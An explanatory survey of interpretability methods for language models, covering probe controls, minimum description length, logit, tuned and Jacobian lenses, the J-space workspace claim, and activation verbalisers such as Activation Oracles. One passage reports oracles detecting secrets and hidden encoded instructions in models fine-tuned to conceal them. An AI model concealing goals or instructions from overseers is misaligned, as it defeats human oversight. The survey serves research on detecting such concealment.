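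| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |

The large MLP is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 20 points more accurate on the arbitrary ones. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real tags, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, the usual way of regularising probes at the time, did not help, leaving the large MLP with a selectivity of 4.1.

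On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, the large MLP scored 92.3%. It scored 93.0% on a control in which each word type always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, so the probe's selectivity was negative. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the same method to part-of-speech tags.

Selectivity measures what a probe can memorise, not what it did on the real task. A large MLP might read part of speech directly from the activations even though it could have memorised the tags. The control score also depends partly on the activations, because a probe can't memorise a tag for a word it can't recognise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that uses trained prompts instead of a separate classifier scored 74.48% on arbitrary tags. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison,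 although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

### Untrained models as a baseline

Another way to estimate how much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself is to train the probe on activations from an untrained network. Such a network still mixes information between words and usually keeps enough of it for a probe to identify the input. Hewitt and Manning used this kind of baseline when they probed BERT for parse trees.

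Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and put an untrained network on top. A linear probe on that network scored 96.3% on part of speech, against 97.2% on ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6% on its second. The second layer's lead over the untrained network is only 0.3 points, so accuracy alone gives little evidence that it learned anything about part of speech. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network, 26.0 for the first layer and 31.4 for the second. Hewitt and Liang explain that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe that does well there must rely more on information ELMo computed from context. That's plausible, but the control task shows only that word identity is harder to read, and the claim about context is an inference.

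The meaning of the baseline depends on which weights researchers randomise. If they keep the trained word vectors, the comparison isolates the effect of learning to process context, whereas randomising every weight also includes the effect of training the word vectors. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses narrower controls that keep a single property of the trained weights and randomise the rest.

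### Minimum description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) turns that difference into a score. Suppose Alice has a set of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.8 takes about 0.32.

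Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the cost of the probe has to enter somewhere. In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe, from the same random seed, on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain after each block. With blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, the total is

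$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples.

Take 16 examples with four possible labels, and suppose for simplicity that the probe gives every true label in a block the same probability.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Real labels | Arbitrary labels |
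|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | nothing | 4 × log₂ 4 = 8.0 bits | 8.0 bits |
| 5–8 | 1–4 | $p$ = 0.5, so 4 × 1 = 4.0 bits | $p$ = 0.25, so 4 × 2 = 8.0 bits |
| 9–16 | 1–8 | $p$ = 0.8, so 8 × 0.32 = 2.6 bits | $p$ = 0.5, so 8 × 1 = 8.0 bits |
| Total | | 14.6 bits | 24.0 bits |

Encoding the 16 labels without a probe would take 32 bits. Given enough data, a probe might be equally accurate on both sets of labels, but the arbitrary labels take more bits to encode because the probe needs more examples to learn them.

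Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a larger probe, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's word vectors, this probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on arbitrary ones, so selectivity was negative. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the arbitrary ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the arbitrary tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

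A variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision, gave lengths similar to the earlier ones, at 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the arbitrary tags. This method prunes the probe as it trains. It cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the arbitrary tags.

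Code length also separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified part of speech with 97.8% accuracy, and probes on a randomised version reached 95.7%. The code length was about 50% greater for the randomised version, at 294 kilobits compared with 192.

These controls don't distinguish the labelled property from others that correlate with it. If a correlated property is easy to read from the activations, the labels will compress well too.

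### Does mutual information favour simple probes?

Selectivity and code length both penalise probes that learn too much of the task themselves instead of reading the information from the model's representations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

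1. The purpose of probing is to find out how much information an activation $R$ carries about a label $T$. The natural measure is mutual information, $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$, which is the drop in uncertainty about the label once the activation is known.
2. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss is never below $H(T \mid R)$, and the excess is the probe's own error. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound.
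3. The model computes its activations from the sentence $S$, and computation can't add information about the label. So $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.
4. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations. In principle, then, a function could recover the sentence from the activations, so no information has been lost either, and $I(T;R) = I(T;S)$.

Measured by mutual information, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw sentence does. The same would be true of an untrained network, as long as it gives different sentences different activations. Mutual information gives no reason to prefer a simple probe, and a perfect probe would only measure how much information sentences carry about their syntax, which is a fact about language.

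Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The best solution to such a task is a lookup table that returns each word's label from the training set. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

The first step of this argument is questionable, though the later steps are sound. All the information can be present in a form that is hard to use, as it is in the pixels of a lion picture, and researchers usually want to know how easily they can extract a property. Later parts of a model have limited capacity, so they can use information more readily if it is already in a simple form. A simple probe is a rough test of whether it is.

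Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reply, but point out that ease of extraction is hard to define. Counting a probe's layers is not enough, since one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough. Code length is one candidate measure, because it increases when a probe needs more examples or weights.

Their own experiments show why ease of extraction matters. They trained deep probes on a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages and compared them with probes on fastText vectors, which ignore a word's context. In theory, BERT's activations carry at least as much information as these vectors. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimated information about part of speech was lower for BERT, by up to 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the tag, because the probes couldn't extract all of the information with the data available.

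### Properties the task does not need

A property may be easy to extract from a model even when it doesn't help the model with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They restricted one version of the training data to pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task.

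The researchers froze the encoders and trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one encoder, a recurrent network that averages its states, the probe scored 82.8%, where chance was 50%. When the encoder had trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses, the probe scored 82.9%. The verbs in the test set didn't appear in the probe's training set, so the probe couldn't have reached these scores by memorising the tense of each verb.

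Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors. On the full training data, starting from random vectors instead reduced the same encoder's probe accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. With random vectors, the probes still beat chance, even when the encoder had seen only past-tense sentences.

Ravichander and colleagues gave a clearer demonstration with an artificial task, in which networks had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks keep it when they have spare capacity.

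These encoders are much simpler than a modern transformer, but they show that a probe can decode a property that the model doesn't use. No control on the probe can establish that the model uses the property. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the model. Amnesic probing, for example, removes the property from the activations and measures the effect on the output.

### Predicting activations from properties

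Probe accuracies for different properties are also hard to compare. In wav2vec2, a speech model, a probe can identify the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks have different numbers of classes and differ in difficulty, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the speaker accounts for more of the activation.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the direction. Their encoding probe is a ridge regression that predicts the activation from a set of known properties. They measure the unexplained variance,

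$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2,$$

then leave out one group of properties, refit the regression and measure it again. The contribution of syntax, for instance, is $UV(\text{all but syntax}) - UV(\text{all})$. Because the other properties stay in the regression, syntax gets credit only for what they can't predict. If two groups overlap heavily, leaving out either one changes little, so Shen and colleagues also remove groups together.

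In the standard wav2vec2, speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity, although the probe accuracies might suggest the reverse. In a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, removing speaker identity left almost all of the variance in the top layers unexplained. Removing speech sounds made hardly any difference, even though an ordinary probe could still decode them from those layers.

In BERT, removing either syntactic properties or word vectors from the regression increased the unexplained variance, and removing word vectors increased it more. This is evidence against the idea that probes find syntax only because it correlates with word identity. It is not conclusive, because the regression used fastText word vectors, and anything about a word that fastText misses could be attributed to syntax. Shen and colleagues add that groups with more or richer properties tend to appear more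 important, and that the method is still correlational. Explaining a large share of the variance also doesn't prove that a property matters to the model, and a direction along which activations barely vary could still have a large effect on the output.

### Which probes count as simple?

Researchers often choose linear probes because they are unlikely to be solving the task themselves. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, looked for a more principled reason. They prove that, under mild conditions, if two models give identical output scores on every input, their final-layer activations are related by an invertible affine map, $h' = Ah + b$. The choice between $h$ and $h'$ is then arbitrary, so it shouldn't affect whether a property is readable. If a family of probes can compute a score from $h$, it should also be able to compute that score from $h'$.

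They also require the family to be shallow, which they define as having a finite number of adjustable coefficients that combine linearly. The only families that satisfy both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree (apart from the family that always outputs zero). Linear probes are degree 1. Probes restricted to a few individual coordinates fail the first condition, because a change of coordinates can spread the same information over all of them.

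A quadratic (degree 2) probe also uses products of coordinates. Let $a$ and $b$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the label be whether they are equal. The product $ab$ predicts the label, but no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ does. When Lee and Kondor embedded two such variables in a 64-dimensional space, a linear probe scored 50.1% and a quadratic probe scored 100%. However, a full quadratic probe on GPT-2's 768 coordinates has 296,065 coefficients, while a linear probe has 769. They therefore favour a compact form, which adds a linear term to a product of two linear scores.

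A compact quadratic probe was tested on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using scores from linear probes on each word. On Pythia-410m, a small open language model, it reached an AUROC of 0.955, against 0.755 for a linear combination and 0.872 for a full quadratic probe. However, the subjects and verbs came from different sentences, so the model had never processed them together, and the probe itself must have computed whether they agreed.

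That is a problem if the aim is to learn what the model has computed. Truth on the negated city statements had the same product form, $a \times n$. A linear probe that succeeds on both plain and negated statements is evidence that the model has already combined the two factors, whereas a quadratic probe could succeed even if the activations held them separately. Lee and Kondor's theorem identifies families of probes that don't depend on arbitrary coordinates, but researchers still have to decide how much computation to allow the probe. The exact result also covers only the final layer, and most probing is done on earlier layers.

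### What a careful study reports

A single accuracy from a single probe is not enough to compare layers or models. In Voita and Titov's experiments, probes on ELMo's first and second layers scored 97.48% and 97.31% with one random seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. A careful study therefore reports results for several seeds and more than one probe size, along with a code length or a curve of accuracy against the number of training examples. It also reports the scores of an untrained model and of a predictor that sees only the text, like the spelling baseline that undercut the New York map result.

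The control task should match the most likely shortcut in the data, which isn't always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the shuffled control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The control probes had the same architecture and regularisation as the real ones, without which the gap would be hard to interpret.

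The best way to check whether a probe relies on a correlate of the property is to test it on data where the property and its likely correlates don't consistently occur together, such as negated statements or verbs the probe has never seen. If no such data exists, researchers can give the probe the suspected correlate as an extra input and see whether the activation still improves accuracy, or they can use an encoding probe. If a probe passes all of these checks, researchers can claim that this kind of probe can decode the property from the layer tested, on data like the test set.

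## Decoding activations into the model's own vocabulary

A lens turns an intermediate activation into scores over the model's vocabulary by reusing the output layer that the model uses to pick its next token. It doesn't need labels chosen in advance, so it can turn up words nobody was looking for. Every probe does need such labels, according to teaching material from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University.

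### The logit lens

A transformer's final residual-stream vector is the activation $h_\ell$ after any earlier layer $\ell$ plus whatever the later layers add. The logit lens leaves out those additions and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$ directly to $h_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

This is the prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers.

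nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried it on a 48-layer version of GPT-2, using text from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", the top token at some intermediate layers was "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor". Later layers replaced it with "oregressive", the correct continuation. After "model with 175" an earlier guess was "million" and the final one a comma, though the text goes on with "billion". In general the first layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then improved gradually.

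The lens can miss information that the model holds. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the lens's top guess only in the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the word, or it couldn't have copied it. nostalgebraist later checked how each layer ranked the input tokens. Many stayed in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, which is well above chance but too low to appear in a list of top guesses.

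The logit lens is still a standard tool. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave it, among other tools, to an AI agent that works out what a model's components do.

### When layers use different coordinates

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why this roughly holds in GPT-2. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so the coordinates stay the same by default. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But a model could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and the lens would then produce gibberish.

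The logit lens can assign a high probability to a different token from the one the model predicts. This happens in a toy model with two coordinates, two tokens and no normalisation. The unembedding matrix is the identity, so the first coordinate of the final vector is the score of token 1 and the second is the score of token 2. The layers after an intermediate activation $h$ swap its two coordinates. For $h = (2, 0)$, the logit lens gives token 1 a probability of 0.88, but the model's final vector is $(0, 2)$, so the model gives 0.88 to token 2.

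### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. Their tuned lens adds a learned correction at each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

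The model stays fixed while training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\big\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the lens's distribution is from the model's final one, and is zero when they match. The target is the model's own output, so training still requires no labels. In the toy case, training would find the matrix that swaps the coordinates, and the lens would correctly decode $(2,0)$ as token 2.

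On one passage, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo before layer 21, while the logit lens gave none. The tuned lens's predictions also tended to converge smoothly on the final output, predicting the text better with each layer.

But this loss rewards predicting the output by any available means. Suppose the toy model has a third coordinate that always equals the first in the training text, but which the later layers ignore. The tuned lens can use either coordinate without increasing the loss, so it may read the one that has no effect on the output. It may also show the final answer in place of an intermediate step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to identify Mars and then give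 its colour. The table shows the top readings, with depth on a scale from 0 (first layer) to 100 (last).

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 38 | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | red | color |
| Upper layers, from about 58 | Mars, then red | red | Mars, then red |
| Final few layers | red | red | red |

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens decoded very little from the activations. Its predictions there were better than the logit lens's because of the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant, the two lenses' outputs in those layers became almost identical.

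The tuned lens matched the model's final prediction best at every depth, so it suits a researcher who wants to know how early the output becomes predictable. It is a poor choice for finding the model's intermediate steps.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built their lens from cause and effect instead of prediction. If we nudge one coordinate of an intermediate activation, every coordinate of the final vector shifts a little. The Jacobian is the matrix of those rates of change. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages it over many contexts:

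$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The average covers a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens, every position $t$ in them, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, so it includes effects on the next token and on words the model might produce later. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens.

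In the toy case the final vector is $(h_2, h_1)$, so

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the lens reads token 2, as it should. The third coordinate that could mislead the tuned lens has a derivative of zero, so the J-lens ignores it.

Averaging over contexts keeps the lens from decoding an intermediate concept as the answer it leads to. Strengthening a "spider" direction raises the score of "8" in a prompt about how many legs a spider has, but in most other text it makes the model more likely to mention spiders. Suppose the direction raises the score of "spider" by one unit in nine contexts out of ten, and the score of "8" by one unit in the tenth. The average effect is 0.9 on "spider" and 0.1 on "8", so the lens outputs "spider" even in the prompt where the model is about to answer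 "8".

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a known word that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered these words best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two sets. However, the J-lens's inventors ran this comparison on the task they designed it for, and on the two sets where the tuned lens did worst, the next token was only a full stop or a line break. The J-lens vectors also did better when the researchers intervened on them, which is a harder test than reading words from activations.

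In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens produced mostly noise before about layer 38 on the 100-point scale, and after about layer 92 it gave only the next token. To check whether the early noise was a failure of the lens, the researchers fed the model blends of two country names' embeddings and tracked the activations without using any lens. Early activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. Something in the model does change at that depth, but a better lens might still be able to read something in earlier layers.

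### What "J-space" denotes

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a vector $v_i$ for one token in the vocabulary. The J-space at a layer is the set of points that one can build from a few of these vectors with non-negative weights:

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i \;:\; c_i \ge 0,\ |S| \le k\Big\}$$

Gurnee and colleagues usually set $k$ to 25 or less, because about 25 vectors are active above chance at a typical position.

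Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace. There are more J-lens vectors than coordinates, and they typically span the whole residual stream, so combining enough of them could produce any activation. The J-space is small because $k$ limits how many can be combined. For example, the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ span the plane, but with $k = 1$ their J-space is only two rays. The J-space component of the activation $(3,1)$ is the nearest point on those rays, $(3,0)$, and the remainder is $(0,1)$. In Sonnet 4.5, the component is far smaller than in this example and never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

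Other descriptions are looser. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the J-space a "reportable subframe", which refers to the collection of vectors. A plain-language summary from Anthropic uses the phrase "J-space patterns". Neither phrase mentions the limit on how many vectors can combine. Without that limit, the J-space would not be a small part of the activations.

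### Reasoning steps and planned words

A word in a lens reading could be a by-product that the model never uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping concepts. For a source token $s$ and a target token $t$, they put the two J-lens vectors in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, read the activation's coordinates along them, $c = V^{\dagger}h$ (where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse), and exchanged the two:

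$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the entries of $c$. Everything in the activation perpendicular to the two vectors stays as it was.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the activations changed the answer to "6". Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative made the matching answer the model's top prediction in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

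Swaps of intermediate concepts like "spider" took effect about 17% earlier than direct swaps of answers like "8", which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" vector already contained a little of "8", and the swap worked by inserting the new answer, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

The lens also showed words the model planned to write. Asked to complete a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote a line ending in "coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the model began the line. When researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the line ended in "morning light", so the intervention also changed the word before the rhyme. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near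 the end.

The researchers also compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. For each unspoken concept, they fitted a difference-in-means probe on other prompts that implied it. The J-space component typically explained only 10–15% of the probe vector's variance. Yet swapping that component alone redirected the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, the rate for the remainder fell to 6%. Most of a probe's direction can therefore lie in parts of the activation that have little effect on the answer.

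The swaps work better for some kinds of concepts than for others. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country for another across questions about capitals, languages and so on, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 cases. When they swapped number words, it changed to match in none of 48. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number tokens miss the representation the model uses.

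### The global workspace claim

Global workspace theory is an account of conscious access in the brain. It holds that many specialised processes run in parallel outside awareness, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning once it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that many processes can read from. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar functional role in language models. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

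A model can use some information without the J-space. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" along the J-lens vectors. The model then said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model represents the passage's language in more than one form, and the J-lens vectors control only some of the ways it uses that information.

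Researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. In the strongest version of this intervention, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely dropped on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell much less when the model could write out its steps. MLP blocks in the middle layers also amplified J-lens vectors roughly ten times as strongly as random directions.

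Anthropic's summary simplifies the results when it describes Claude as losing its "higher-order cognitive functions" while still recalling simple facts. Scores on translation and on TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, also fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they can't predict which tasks need the J-space, and they suggest that "automatic" processing could be defined as processing that doesn't need it. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. The link to verbal report also partly follows from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output. The reasoning experiments are better evidence, because the lens's construction doesn't guarantee that replacing "spider" with "ant" will make the model give the number of legs an ant has.

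The researchers acknowledge that the parallel with the brain is incomplete. Workspace theory involves recurrent loops, while a transformer's layers run once in order for each token. The theory also involves separate specialised processors, and the researchers did not show that the rest of the network divides into these.

### Missing concepts and outside checks

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only represent concepts that fit in a single token. It shows "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to combine. Gurnee and colleagues tried a "template lens" for longer words. They had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 words, averaged the activations just before the word, and derived a direction from each average. This recovered concepts of up to four tokens about as reliably as single-token ones,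 but like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

A reading is also an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear with no indication of how the model relates them. Some readings make no sense to the researchers. Methods that describe activations in sentences, such as Patchscopes, can express these relations, but they require more computation and may include details that are not in the activation.

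There is still little independent evidence. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses that the company invited. One is by Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired the work. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the paper's authors during the writing, and some of the paper's later experiments address those questions, so their role was closer to peer review than to replication. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

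The main experiments used Claude models, whose weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat them exactly. But Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and many of their prompts, and the website Neuronpedia hosts J-lens readings for open models. Researchers can therefore test whether the swaps and the band of working layers also appear in models that Anthropic didn't train. Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied large models and don't know whether smaller ones have a comparable J-space.

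## Describing activations in sentences

Since about 2024, researchers have been giving activations to language models as input and having the models describe them in sentences. Sentences can express relations that a lens's list of tokens leaves out. A model used this way is called a verbaliser.

### Inserting an activation into another prompt

Early verbalisers required no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) describes the general method, which is to save an activation from a model's run on one prompt, then insert it into a second run whose prompt encourages the model to put the activation into words. SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) works in much the same way and has the model explain the activation in sentences.

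One Patchscopes prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The examples show the model a pattern of repeating whatever comes before the arrow. To read the activation at "is" in "The capital of France is", a researcher saves that vector at some layer, runs the model on the repetition prompt, and replaces the vector at "?" with the saved one. The remaining layers then process the prompt as if the saved vector were the next word to repeat. The model should continue with "→ Paris" if the vector mainly encodes "Paris", or "→ is" if it still mainly encodes the word "is".

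In general, the researcher chooses a source layer $\ell$ and position $i$, a target layer $\ell^*$ and position $i^*$, and a map $f$ between them:

$$h^{\text{target}}_{\ell^*,\,i^*} \leftarrow f\big(h^{\text{source}}_{\ell,\,i}\big)$$

If $f$ is the identity and $\ell^*$ is the final layer, the vector passes through only the normalisation and the unembedding matrix, so the method reduces to the logit lens. If $f$ is instead a learned affine map at the same layer, the method becomes the tuned lens. Inserting the vector at an earlier layer leaves more layers to turn it into a description.

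It also gives the model an unfamiliar input. The layers after $\ell^*$ learned to process vectors that the layers before them produce. A vector from the middle of the network may have a different size or use different coordinates, and the model may respond to this mismatch instead of the vector's content. In the example, it might repeat "hello". *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes an attempt to read the topics of scientific documents from averaged activations. When asked what the document was about, the model answered that the document was empty. A prompt that began like an abstract produced some information about the topic, but 100 of the 500 outputs became repetitive.

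### Training on questions and answers

Fine-tuning can train a language model to handle activations as input. Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the name LatentQA for the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, and built a dataset of activations, questions and answers for it.

To make one example, researchers take a conversation in which the assistant is told, for instance, to talk like a pirate. They run the target model on the conversation and save the activations $H$ from some of the tokens. Because they know the instruction, they can write a question $q$, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the correct answer $a$. When the activations come from the user's message or the reply, the verbaliser has to infer the instruction from its effect on these later tokens.

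The verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by the question, and software inserts the saved activations at the placeholders. Training leaves the target model fixed and adjusts the verbaliser's weights $\phi$ to minimise

$$-\sum_j \log p_\phi\big(a_j \mid H,\, q,\, a_{<j}\big)$$

where $a_j$ is the $j$-th token of the answer. This is ordinary next-token training with a new kind of input. The correct answers come from the text of the conversation, so the loss rewards any route to them, including one that first reconstructs the text.

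### Activation Oracles and Predictive Concept Decoders

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, asked whether more varied training would produce a general-purpose verbaliser. They combined Pan and colleagues' data with seven classification datasets, which they recast as yes-or-no questions, and with a task that needs no labels. In that task, the oracle receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and must predict up to 20 tokens that come before or after them. The full mixture had about a million examples. They also changed how the activations enter the model. Each activation $v_i$ is rescaled and added to the vector $h_i$ already at the placeholder:

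$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The added vector therefore always has the same length as the one it joins, which removes one source of mismatch.

The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models. On models that hint at a secret word without stating it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow a hidden encoded instruction, it scored 59%, against 52% for the earlier method. It matched the earlier method at identifying what a model had been fine-tuned on. Simple prompting tricks beat it on one of the four tasks. More varied training data improved results even when the number of examples stayed at 400,000, and using the full million improved them further.

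The oracles also guess when they have little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) measured how well an oracle's probability for its own answer separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.67 for an oracle on Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 for one on Gemma-3-27B, so filtering by confidence works much better for some models than for others. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tried better conversations, activations from several layers at once and a stronger injection, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better unsupervised training task.

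*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses unlabelled text for its main training stage. An encoder compresses the target model's activations into a few active concepts from a learned list, and a decoder must use those concepts to predict the text that follows. The decoder receives information about the activations only through these concepts, so researchers can inspect which ones it used for an answer. The decoder's predictions improved steadily during training. However, some concepts tended to fall out of use, and without an extra loss term to keep them active, the concepts' precision and coverage stopped improving or declined.

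### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, drop the questions altogether. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. A verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

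$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is the $R^2$ of the reconstructed activations. If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.8, and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 0.24, the FVE is $1 - 0.24/0.8 = 0.7$.

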